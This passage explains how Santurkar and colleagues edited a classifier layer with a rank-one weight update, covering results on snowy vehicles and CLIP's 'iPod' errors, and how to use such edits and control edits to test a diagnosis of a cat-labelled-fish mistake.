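A correct diagnosis should also predict what happens when someone changes the network itself. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, change one layer so that it treats one concept as another. They take a picture and an altered copy, such as a police van on a road and the same van with snow pasted over the road. The layer's inputs at the snowy positions are the keys, and its outputs at the same positions in the original picture are the values. The edit looks for new weights W′ that turn those keys into those values:

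W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

The vector d is the main direction of the keys, C describes how the layer's inputs usually vary, and Λ is the column of numbers that the search adjusts. Any other input k changes the output by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹d) · k, so the edit affects an input in proportion to how much the input overlaps with the edited direction. For example, suppose C plays no role, all directions have length 1, and the edit removes 3 units of fish evidence from water. A feature whose direction overlaps with water by 0.1 then also loses 0.3 units of fish evidence.

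The edit used only this one artificial example, but it reduced a VGG-16's errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, not just police vans. It had little effect on other snowy scenes. Accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test pictures that contained snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three pictures.

Santurkar and colleagues also edited a CLIP model so that it treated the written word "iPod" as blank paper. The edit used only one picture, and it corrected every error in their small test of household objects with "iPod" notes. Because the edit used no class labels, it couldn't simply teach the model the right answers, so the result supports the diagnosis that the written word caused those errors.

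Corrected labels are weaker evidence when the method is less specific. Ordinary retraining on the same picture also fixed many of the "iPod" errors, possibly just by making "iPod" less likely in general. The retrained model either recognised fewer real iPods or associated the word "iPod" with the class of the object in the training picture.

For the cat beside the pond, the experimenter could replace the water behind a dog with dry ground, use the two pictures to edit the layer, then test new pictures. If water caused the error, the network should now label cats beside water "cat", while real fish should mostly keep their label. Cats on a kitchen floor that the network calls fish should still be mislabeled. An edit of the same size to an unrelated concept, such as brick walls, should not change any of these labels. If it corrects the cats too, the improvement came from disturbing the layer,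 and the experimenter still doesn't know why the network called them fish.
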